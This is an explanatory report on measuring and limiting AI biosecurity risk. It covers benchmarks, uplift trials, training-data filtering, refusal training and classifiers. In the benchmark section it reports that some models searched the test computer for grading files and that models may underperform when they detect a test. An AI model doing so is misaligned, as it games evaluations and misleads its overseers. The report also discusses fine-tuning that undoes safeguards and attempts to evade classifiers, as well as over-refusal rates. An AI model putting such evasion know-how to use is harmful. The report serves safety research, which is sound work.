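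The instructions also contained varying amounts of biology, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. The extra detail didn't reliably help, and on one protein it made the results worse, perhaps because it steered the agents towards an incomplete source of data. This is some evidence against the idea that an expert will always get better results from an agent than a beginner, but it comes from only two tools and three proteins.

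### Why a score can be too high or too low

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Two of ABC-Bench's three tasks are saturated. Models can still improve on the question-based tests, but the human baseline is no longer useful as a warning threshold. All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert reference on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The top five scored within one percentage point of one another, which is a single question on a 100-question test, so their order means very little.

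Contamination, where test questions or their answers are in a model's training data, makes scores too high. WMDP-Bio is especially exposed because its questions are public. Keeping questions private reduces the problem, but SecureBio still relies on the companies that license its tests to keep the questions out of their training data. The answer to a private question can also be public. On one ABLE task, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B beat every other model while barely using its tools. Cai and colleagues suspect it was reciting material from its training data. The same model scored zero on the task that involved running a design tool.

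Weak elicitation makes scores understate what models can do. In ABLE, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.29 at running the design tool, but it often stopped when it had barely begun. Leaving out those runs raises its average to 0.97, above the experts' 0.86. The two averages imply that only about three of its ten runs remain, so the 0.97 is uncertain. Still, a user whose agent stopped early would probably tell it to continue, and 0.29 is the more misleading estimate of what the model could do for that user.

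Some models in Reflection AI's tests copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and the marking software treated their answers as missing. Reflection AI corrected for this, but a less careful tester might have reported that those models knew much less than they did.

The number of attempts also changes the result. Beam averaged 27.9% on ABC-Bench's screening task, but its average rises to 51.6% when counting only the best of three attempts at each variation. The higher figure applies only to someone who could recognise the best attempt, which may take expertise.

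A model may also behave differently if it works out that it is being tested. It could do badly on purpose or look for the answers. Reflection AI found that several models speculated about how their work would be graded, and some searched the test computer for grading files. Beam and another open-weight model, Inkling 1T, did this most on the DNA design task. The models that searched found nothing useful and did not consistently score higher. Lee and colleagues say their test contained many clues that it was a test, and they don't know whether this raised or lowered the scores.

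Most of these problems lower scores, so a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe unless the testers tried hard to get a high one.

### How far a high score reaches

A high score on an uncontaminated test shows that a model has the tested knowledge or skill. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a high score means the model can give practical advice that many virologists could not, which is a good reason to take precautions and fund more realistic tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) similarly interprets the agent results as support for the concern that agents may reduce the expertise people need.

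A high score doesn't show that a novice could use the model to make a pathogen. None of the question-based tests involves handling a sample, obtaining materials or noticing that a culture looks wrong. Most of the agent tests end with a computer file. Lee and colleagues, for example, did not check whether the proteins their agents designed would work. The robot experiment did produce real DNA, but with a standard kit and a person helping. Mueller and Donoughe, whose organisation built most of these tests, call it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk.

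Comparing models with experts can also misrepresent what a novice would gain. A model that scores 56% under the all-or-nothing rule makes at least one mistake on 44% of the questions. A novice is less likely than a virologist to spot the mistake, and might spend weeks following bad advice or recover by asking the model what went wrong. Only trials with human participants can show which is more common.

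## Measuring whether AI help changes what people can do

An uplift trial compares how well people with and without AI help do on the same tasks, given the same amount of time. In the largest trials so far, AI helped novices a great deal with biology problems on a computer, but made no clear difference to how many could finish a demanding series of laboratory tasks.

### How an uplift trial works

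Researchers assign participants to groups at random so that talent and motivation differ between the groups only by chance. Both groups can use the internet, but the control group can't use AI. Anyone planning an attack already has a search engine, and if the control group had no internet access, researchers would credit AI with information that people could have looked up.

The tasks use harmless organisms but require skills similar to those needed to work with dangerous ones. Researchers also register in advance what will count as success. Otherwise, they could check dozens of results and report the most striking one.

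Using stand-ins for real pathogens limits what a trial can establish. According to Hindustan Times, no public experiment has shown whether AI can help people make a real pathogen, and making parts of a biological weapon to find out would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

### The largest laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest trial of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use both the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, so those safeguards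 could not limit the help the models gave.

The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson on using AI, but no training in laboratory methods. For each task they received only a goal, and had to find a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was completing three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Together these model much of the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from. After the study ended, but before learning who was in which group, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for virus production because they had supplied too little DNA for the original mark to be realistic.

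Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no effect"

Hong and colleagues tested whether the AI group did better and got a p-value of 0.759. If AI made no difference and the same nine people would have succeeded in either group, random assignment would put at least four of them in the AI group about 76% of the time. The result is therefore unsurprising if AI had no effect, but it is also compatible with a fairly large effect.

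The AI group's success rate was 5.2%, 1.4 percentage points lower than the internet group's 6.6%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (calculated from the counts with Newcombe's method, which suits small numbers) runs from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. At the upper end, the AI group's rate would be double the internet group's, at about 13.5%. Hong and colleagues report the comparison as a ratio, with the AI group succeeding at 0.79 times the internet group's rate and an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above the internet group's.

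Because so few people succeeded, the trial was too small to reliably detect anything but a large effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the results count strongly against an increase that large. But if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Detecting a doubling of the success rate with the 90% reliability they wanted would take roughly 350 people in each group.

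### Signs of a smaller benefit

The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059). It met the standard among people who attended at least 35 sessions, but this comparison is less reliable because struggling participants may have been more likely to stop coming. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

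Hong and colleagues then divided the work into 22 smaller steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group on 21 of them, all except the last step of DNA assembly. This is some evidence that AI helped people start tasks and get further in them, but the 22 results are not independent, because someone who never starts a task misses every step in it.

To get more information from the limited data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in the trial (the three core ones, a pipetting exercise and a measurement of RNA) in one statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and people's skill. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. A 1.4-fold increase would mean that a task 20% of people could do without AI could be done by 28%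 with it. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it carries less weight than the outcome they registered, but it is probably the best single summary of the trial. AI most likely helped a little, and it is unlikely to have more than tripled the chance of success on a typical task.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The effect may have been small because a chatbot can't teach someone to handle cells. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. But Hong and colleagues also found that the models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it less helpful, and those without it became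 more convinced that it would have helped them.

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later examined the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, argues that the original analysis made hands-on work look harder than it was. In the DNA assembly task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials, and only 12 succeeded (21%). But many of the 56 requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29).

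The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, because people who chose correctly were probably also better at lab work. It also comes from the AI group alone, so it can't explain why that group did no better than the other. But it shows that many people failed at a decision they could have made entirely on a computer, where a better model could help most.

### Novices working at a computer

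*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, including several of the SecureBio benchmarks. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. They did better with AI on seven of the eight sets.

| Test | Novices with internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
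| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| ABC-Bench, DNA design | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' overall accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or about 3.4 times. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that number is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so they grow faster than accuracy does.

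The exception was Long-Form Virology, a set of design problems. Everyone who attempted it received the key scientific paper, so AI could not help by finding it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed most of AI's advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants, which makes the result hard to interpret.

Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and working without it. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding tasks. Most of them did only one task, either with AI or without it. Alternating lets each person's answers with AI be compared with their own answers without it, but ten people is a very small sample, however many questions they answer. Some participants had also tested AI models before and may have used them more skilfully than a typical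 beginner.

On most of the tests, the best AI model working alone outscored the novices who were using AI. The novices may have rejected the AI's correct answers or asked it poor questions.

About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards did little to hinder misuse, but the evidence doesn't fully support this, because participants may have met refusals without mentioning them, and many of the questions concerned dual-use knowledge that a model could reasonably share.

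### Why computer and laboratory results differ

Both trials used models from mid-2025, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, so a difference between model generations doesn't explain the gap. The difference in tasks explains more of it. In a benchmark, an expert has already turned the problem into a precise question, so a novice can paste it into a chatbot and submit the reply. Zhang and colleagues found signs that many answers contained text written by a model, so their trial partly measured how well the models themselves could answer the questions.

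In a laboratory, a novice has to notice a problem and describe it before AI can help. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) points out that routine experiments produce ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which benchmarks built from published figures may miss.

A series of tasks is also harder to complete than any one of them. Someone with a 40% chance of completing each of three unrelated tasks has only a 6.4% chance of completing all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). A study that counts only people who finish every task will therefore record very few successes, even if AI helps with parts of the work.

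### The trials that developers run themselves

AI developers also run uplift trials and publish summaries in their system cards. Participants usually write a plan or an experimental protocol, which specialists grade. OpenAI ran an early trial in January 2024 with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students, half of them using GPT-4. Access to the model raised the average accuracy score on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant.

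Anthropic later found larger effects. Zhang and colleagues report that novices using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 made notably better plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter protections to Opus 4. Anthropic has since tested PhD-level experts. Those using its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better virology protocols than those with only the internet, according to Hindustan Times. But every protocol contained an error that would have made the experiment fail.

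Those findings are compatible because a grader can give a protocol credit for each correct part, even though one serious mistake is enough to ruin the experiment. The average score may therefore rise substantially even if there are still no workable protocols.

Anthropic's evaluators also found that the models encouraged experts who proposed unworkable ideas instead of suggesting alternatives. This might waste experts' time, but they are more likely than novices to notice the problem.

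AI developers can easily give participants unreleased models that don't refuse requests, but they also choose the tasks and decide what to publish. Zhang and colleagues add that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants. Developers' own trials are most useful as early warnings, and their reassuring results deserve more caution than their alarming ones because developers benefit from appearing safe.

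### The dispute over hands-on skill

Some researchers think tacit knowledge offers less protection than people have claimed. In the RAND publication *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that most of what someone needs to succeed in a technical project can be put into words, so a language model can supply it. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry and built a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

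The bomb-maker's case shows that a determined amateur can learn dangerous laboratory work alone, but that work was chemistry, not virology, and one success doesn't show how many others tried and failed. The conversations with AI models are even weaker evidence, because Brent and McKelvey asked the questions and judged the answers themselves. The novices in Active Site's trial used newer models and often received bad advice. A model that can give a specialist correct instructions may not give them to a beginner who leaves out an important detail.

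Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, is among the sceptics. He told Hindustan Times that producing a virus takes more than putting genetic material into cells. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, says that anyone who needs a model's help won't know when its advice is bad. Active Site's results support her claim. But the trial provided materials and a laboratory, so it didn't test another of the sceptics' arguments, that materials are hard to get and a laboratory is hard to set up.

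"Tacit knowledge" covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty, which is one reason the two sides misunderstand each other. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They point out that about 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, an international competition in engineering biology, and argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

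Students in a competition have teachers, legal supplies and no need for secrecy, so their success is little evidence of what someone could do alone and in hiding. Active Site's control group is better evidence. More than half of its members learned to grow human cells in eight weeks without a teacher or AI, which Hong and colleagues had not expected. The need for basic handling skills therefore looks like a weak barrier.

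The more important question is whether the basic skills are enough, which is much harder to answer publicly because a convincing demonstration would be dangerous. Only nine of 153 people completed the three core tasks, even though they had the equipment and materials. Inexperience still stopped most people in 2025, but partly because they made wrong choices that better advice could have prevented. Inexperience may therefore become less of a barrier as models improve, even if people's manual skills stay the same.

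### Trials with newer models

Active Site has scheduled a follow-up trial for late 2026, and no results appear to be public yet. In the trials of 2026 models reported so far, such as Anthropic's with Mythos, participants wrote plans and protocols. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that a new trial could show more uplift.

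Forecasters expect only a small change. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that before the 2025 results came out, the median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. Virologists overestimated the most, predicting 30% and 40%. After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat. That would be about five people in a trial of the same size, too few to tell whether AI had helped.

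The forecasters also lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.2%. But they said they would raise it to 0.7% if, in a future trial, 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it.

Marshall and colleagues consider uplift trials too slow and expensive to replace tests of the models themselves. In a personal post published by the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site study, agrees that they are slow, since four frontier models came out while that study's trial was running. But the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, and he considers skilled staff harder to find than money. He proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do. That schedule would suit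 closed models better than open-weight models, because developers of closed models can strengthen safeguards after a bad result.

Righetti also wants researchers to start designing trials with experts. These are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and novel research has no agreed measure of success. Joe Torres, the Active Site study's other senior author, told Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on whether AI gives more help to people with laboratory experience or to people who are simply very good at using AI.

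## Filtering hazardous biology out of language models' training data

Data filtering keeps hazardous biology out of a model from the start, so it still offers some protection after someone downloads an open-weight model. Researchers have therefore focused particularly on how much fine-tuning it takes to undo that protection.

Much of the public evidence starts from one experiment by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with and without text related to hazardous biology, then tried hard to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge.

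### Choosing and removing the text

A developer first has to decide what counts as hazardous, and some use SecureBio's topic lists. O'Brien and colleagues based their definition on WMDP-Bio, the public test of hazardous biological knowledge, and an accompanying collection of 24,453 documents on the same subjects. Both are proxies, related to misuse but fairly harmless in themselves. By using an existing test, the researchers avoided the hardest decision, which is how much legitimate virology to give up.

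A training set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the next step is to find candidates with little computation. A language model listed key terms from the 24,453 documents, such as "pathogen". A simple program then searched all the training data and flagged documents that contained at least two of the terms. The unflagged documents, about 91.6% of the total, went straight into the training set.

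Keywords can't distinguish an article about food hygiene from a paper on modifying a virus. O'Brien and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples to assess the content of documents flagged by keywords. Because the classifier processed only those documents, it took less than 1% as much computing power as training the language model.

The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main round of training and 9.36% in a shorter final round that used more specialised text. The weak filter did the same in the main round, but in the final round it removed only the flagged documents that the classifier also judged hazardous (4.96%). The researchers replaced these with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, so the model still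 trained on a similar amount of scientific text.

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training on the filtered data used some documents twice to reach that total, so less training can't explain a lower score on hazardous biology.

### What the filtered models still knew

The original WMDP-Bio was a poor test because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and the researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50%. They made two stricter versions. One kept the 868 questions that other language models couldn't guess from the answer options alone. For the other, which had 1,076 questions, the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options together.

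The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the multiple-choice version, they did worse than the unfiltered model but better than chance, perhaps because they had learned general tricks for answering such questions. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology.

### Trying to put the knowledge back

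O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on two passes through the whole collection of hazardous-biology proxies, which took about 10,000 steps (updates to the parameters) and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best post-training safeguards in the study.

Those alternatives are forms of unlearning. The study's main one, circuit-breaking, adds small sets of parameters and trains them so that hazardous text no longer produces its usual pattern of activity inside the model, while harmless text still does. In a variant, researchers also disturb the model's internal activity during training to draw out hidden knowledge. Another widely used method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), pushes the model's internal representation of hazardous text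 towards a random direction.

Unlearning is easier to reverse than filtering because it probably leaves much of the knowledge in place. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the circuit-broken models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the hazardous knowledge quickly came back. Those articles contained little that could have taught it, so the models must have retained it. The same training didn't change the filtered models' scores.

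Circuit-breaking had some advantages over filtering. It lowered multiple-choice scores further and held up better when the researchers put worked examples before the question. Models with both safeguards generally resisted the attacks best.

The researchers also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with incorrect information and added the rewritten versions to the training data. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and it often raised scores on the hazardous-knowledge test. They suspect that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

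### Filtering words instead of whole documents

A document filter discards harmless paragraphs along with hazardous ones, and it misses a hazardous sentence in an otherwise harmless document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tested this by removing medical content while trying to keep biology, because the models they trained were too small to show any dangerous ability.

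Their classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" can mean a pathogen or malware. They tried two ways of handling the flagged tokens. In the first, the model reads the tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the second, a placeholder replaces each token, so the model never sees the original.

The second method, token removal, had the larger effect. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The study trained larger models on more text, so computing power grew with roughly the square of model size, and the two fractions correspond to unfiltered models with about 20 million and 330 million parameters. The smallest models in the study had 61 million, so the 1/7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, and it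 is less certain than the finding that token removal works better.

Both kinds of filtering reduced scores on two medical exams to around chance. Token filtering also slightly reduced scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but had no visible effect on scores in other subjects.

After Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions, the model with medical tokens removed from its training data refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more questions on other subjects. They think the task is easy because the model only has to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. Earlier studies of toxic language found something like the opposite, perhaps because a filtered model can't recognise what it should refuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a related reason for the difference. Giving scientific help takes precise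 knowledge from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be offensive without any particular knowledge.

The document-filtered model did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. But the token-filtered models struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who removed a whole field would find it hard to train the model to answer some questions in that field and refuse others.

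Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of the classifier's labels and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text compensated for a poor classifier, but it also made the models worse at everything else.

### Confining biology to removable parameters

Developers can also let a model learn the hazardous material, but only in parameters they can later delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of each layer for biology. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved parameters. For a sample of other articles, the researchers switched those parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles updated the whole model. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters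 to zero.

Labelling mistakes do less harm with this method. Once the reserved parameters hold most of the biology, an unlabelled biology article tends to change those parameters more than the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues measured this effect while trying to remove Spanish from a bilingual model. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, and the rest of the model learned only as much from them as it normally would from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many.

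Using Wikipedia as training data, the researchers compared their method with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Their method left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did, and with more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Training took about 5% or 6% more computing power to reach the same general ability as an ordinary model. One training run produces two models, a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

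*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters the data and, at intervals during training, also adjusts the model's parameters to make it worse at predicting medical text. This makes medicine harder for the model to learn later, so fine-tuning takes longer.

All four studies measured how much fine-tuning it takes to undo a safeguard:

| Study | Largest model | Topic removed | Fine-tuning needed to undo the safeguard |
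|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Hazardous-biology proxies | Document filtering: over 10 times as much as circuit-breaking |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Document filtering: 1.5 times as much as RMU; token removal: 13 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Document filtering: about 7 times as much as RMU; removable parameters: about 7 times |
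| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Filtering with suppression: over 20 times as much as filtering alone |

Document filtering beat unlearning in every comparison, by a factor ranging from 1.5 to more than 10. The studies' different topics and unlearning methods may explain some of this variation. Differences in how strictly they filtered may explain more of it, since O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Rathi and Radford balanced missed documents against wrongly removed ones. Removable parameters were no harder to undo than the strict filter, so their main advantage is preserving more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

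### The price of undoing a filter

Fine-tuning costs so little that even a tenfold increase leaves the cost small. The 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning were less than 0.06% of the model's original training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such run costs about $50 in rented computing time. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could almost certainly continue for thousands.

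They think good data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The WMDP tests and datasets, which cover more than biology, cost over $200,000 to make, and hazardous documents would probably be harder to assemble than proxies. That is plausible, but nobody has established how many documents an attacker would need or of what quality. Maiwald and colleagues add that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a model.

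Neither obstacle helps much once someone has overcome it, because that person can publish the modified model for others to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards. Filtering therefore protects best against people who use the original model without modifying it. Closed-weight models benefit more from filtering, since outsiders can fine-tune them only if the developer offers that as a service.

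### When the user supplies the text

A model trained on filtered data can still use biological information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Circuit-broken models often failed even then, as their designers intended, which is a good reason to combine the two safeguards. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

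This matters more as language models become agents that search the web on their own. Anyone who finds a hazardous paper can read the facts in it without AI, but a beginner may need help understanding them or working out why an experiment failed. The test doesn't show whether a filtered model could give that help, because the researchers chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer from the abstract.

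Filtering may still make misuse of a closed-weight model easier to detect. Rathi and Radford argue that a model without the background knowledge would have to reason at length about a hazardous task, which would give the developer's classifiers more text to check. Because a filtered model can use text it is given, a developer could also support legitimate research by connecting the model to a database of sensitive papers for trusted users only.

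### Lost biology and larger models

The documents that a filter removes include a lot of ordinary science. Shilov and colleagues report that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the documents it should, but that only 44% of those it flags belong to the target, and the rest are harmless. The finding of no noticeable loss concerned abilities unrelated to biology, so it is little evidence of what a virologist or vaccine developer would lose. O'Brien and colleagues expect better classifiers to remove less harmless text, but developers would still have to decide what to do with text that is truly dual-use.

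A developer of a closed-weight model could offer the filtered version to the public and the full version to vetted researchers. Rathi and Radford found that the developer could train the missing material back in reasonably efficiently, without starting from scratch.

Nobody has shown publicly that filtering works equally well on the most capable models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than other open models of their size, handled only text and had not been trained as chatbots. Reflection AI trained Beam, its open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens, about 43 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models were trained on.

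Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues cite other work that found the same in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. But larger models also learn more from each example, so a few missed documents might eventually be enough to teach them hazardous information. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could also work out such information from harmless text that no filter would remove. A developer might not discover either problem until the end of a long and expensive training run.

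### What developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all mentioned filtering harmful content from training data. When O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025, they found that no developer had explained precisely what it removed, how much it removed, what method it used or how it checked the result. Researchers at Anthropic have published an experiment on filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the experiment doesn't show which filters, if any, the company applies to the models it sells.

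Reflection AI is more specific about Beam. The company removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training data, but its account doesn't describe a biology filter. It plans to use filters tailored to individual harms for future models.

Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, even though other researchers had used filtering to greatly reduce hazardous knowledge in their own models. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on how developers filter the data. But in the reports they publish with their models, developers often leave out how much data they removed and how much computing power they used to filter it. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's filter removed too little or whether filtering works less well on a more capable model.

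## Refusals, classifiers and account monitoring

A developer can try to stop a language model from sharing hazardous biology it has already learned. A company that runs the model on its own computers usually trains it to refuse certain requests, uses classifiers to check requests and answers, and has staff review suspicious accounts. These measures can work well against openly hazardous questions. The strictest of 52 models that SecureBio compared refused about 96% of such questions, but it also refused nearly a quarter of the harmless ones.

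### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training has to teach a model what to answer as well as what to decline. If every training example about viruses ended in a refusal, the model would probably learn to refuse anything about viruses. So when Reflection AI trained its open-weight model Beam, it included harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The company gave an AI model a written safety policy and a request, and the model produced several possible answers with the reasoning behind each. Another model discarded any answer that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The company then had the reasoning rewritten to remove recitations of the policy, and trained a "safety teacher" model on the remaining answers and their rewritten reasoning. It did not give the teacher the policy during training, so the teacher had to learn the principles from the examples.

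After each round, Reflection AI generated prompts that still drew harmful or overcautious answers and added them to the examples for the next round. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Finally, it trained Beam to imitate the safety teacher and a separate teacher with strong general abilities.

In the company's own tests, which cover many kinds of harm, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. Better training might raise both rates, but a developer that hosts its own model can also add a separate check and update that check without retraining the model.

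### Classifiers on requests and answers

Anthropic bases its classifiers on what it calls a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what its Claude models may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company uses the rules to generate artificial training examples, so it doesn't need a large collection of real attempts at misuse. To change what the classifiers block, the company can rewrite the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

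Anthropic's first generation of safeguards used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Some answers look harmless unless read alongside the request, so Anthropic built a single classifier that reads both together. It was more accurate but increased the computing needed to run the model by 50%.

Anthropic reduced the computing power its classifiers use by checking conversations in two stages. A very small classifier, called a probe, screens every conversation using the model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway. Only conversations that look suspicious go on to a second classifier, which uses more computing power. A false alarm from the probe leads to a second check rather than a refusal, so Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive without annoying many users.

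The company has published false-alarm and computation figures for both generations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of the first generation on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude's free and paying users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased computation by 23.7%. The second generation refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it adds roughly 1% to computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the newer system, reports that the system needs one-fortieth as much computation as the single classifier running on every conversation.

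Some attempts to get around classifiers still succeed, but in Anthropic's tests the first generation of classifiers blocked about 95% of the attempts that would have gotten past Claude's refusal training alone.

The false-alarm figures are averages over all users, most of whom probably never ask about virology, so a rate that looks negligible across a whole service could still be a regular nuisance to a microbiologist. Suppose 2% of requests concern biology and every false alarm falls on one of them. The newer system, with a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, would then refuse 2.5% of harmless biology requests, and the older one, at 0.38%, would refuse 19%. The 2% is invented, and some false alarms must fall on chemistry and other subjects.

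### Why most alarms can be false

Hazardous requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier may flag many more harmless requests than hazardous ones. For example, if a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are hazardous, a classifier that catches 95% of the hazardous requests flags 95 and misses five. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless requests, it produces 999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged requests, or about 9%, are hazardous.

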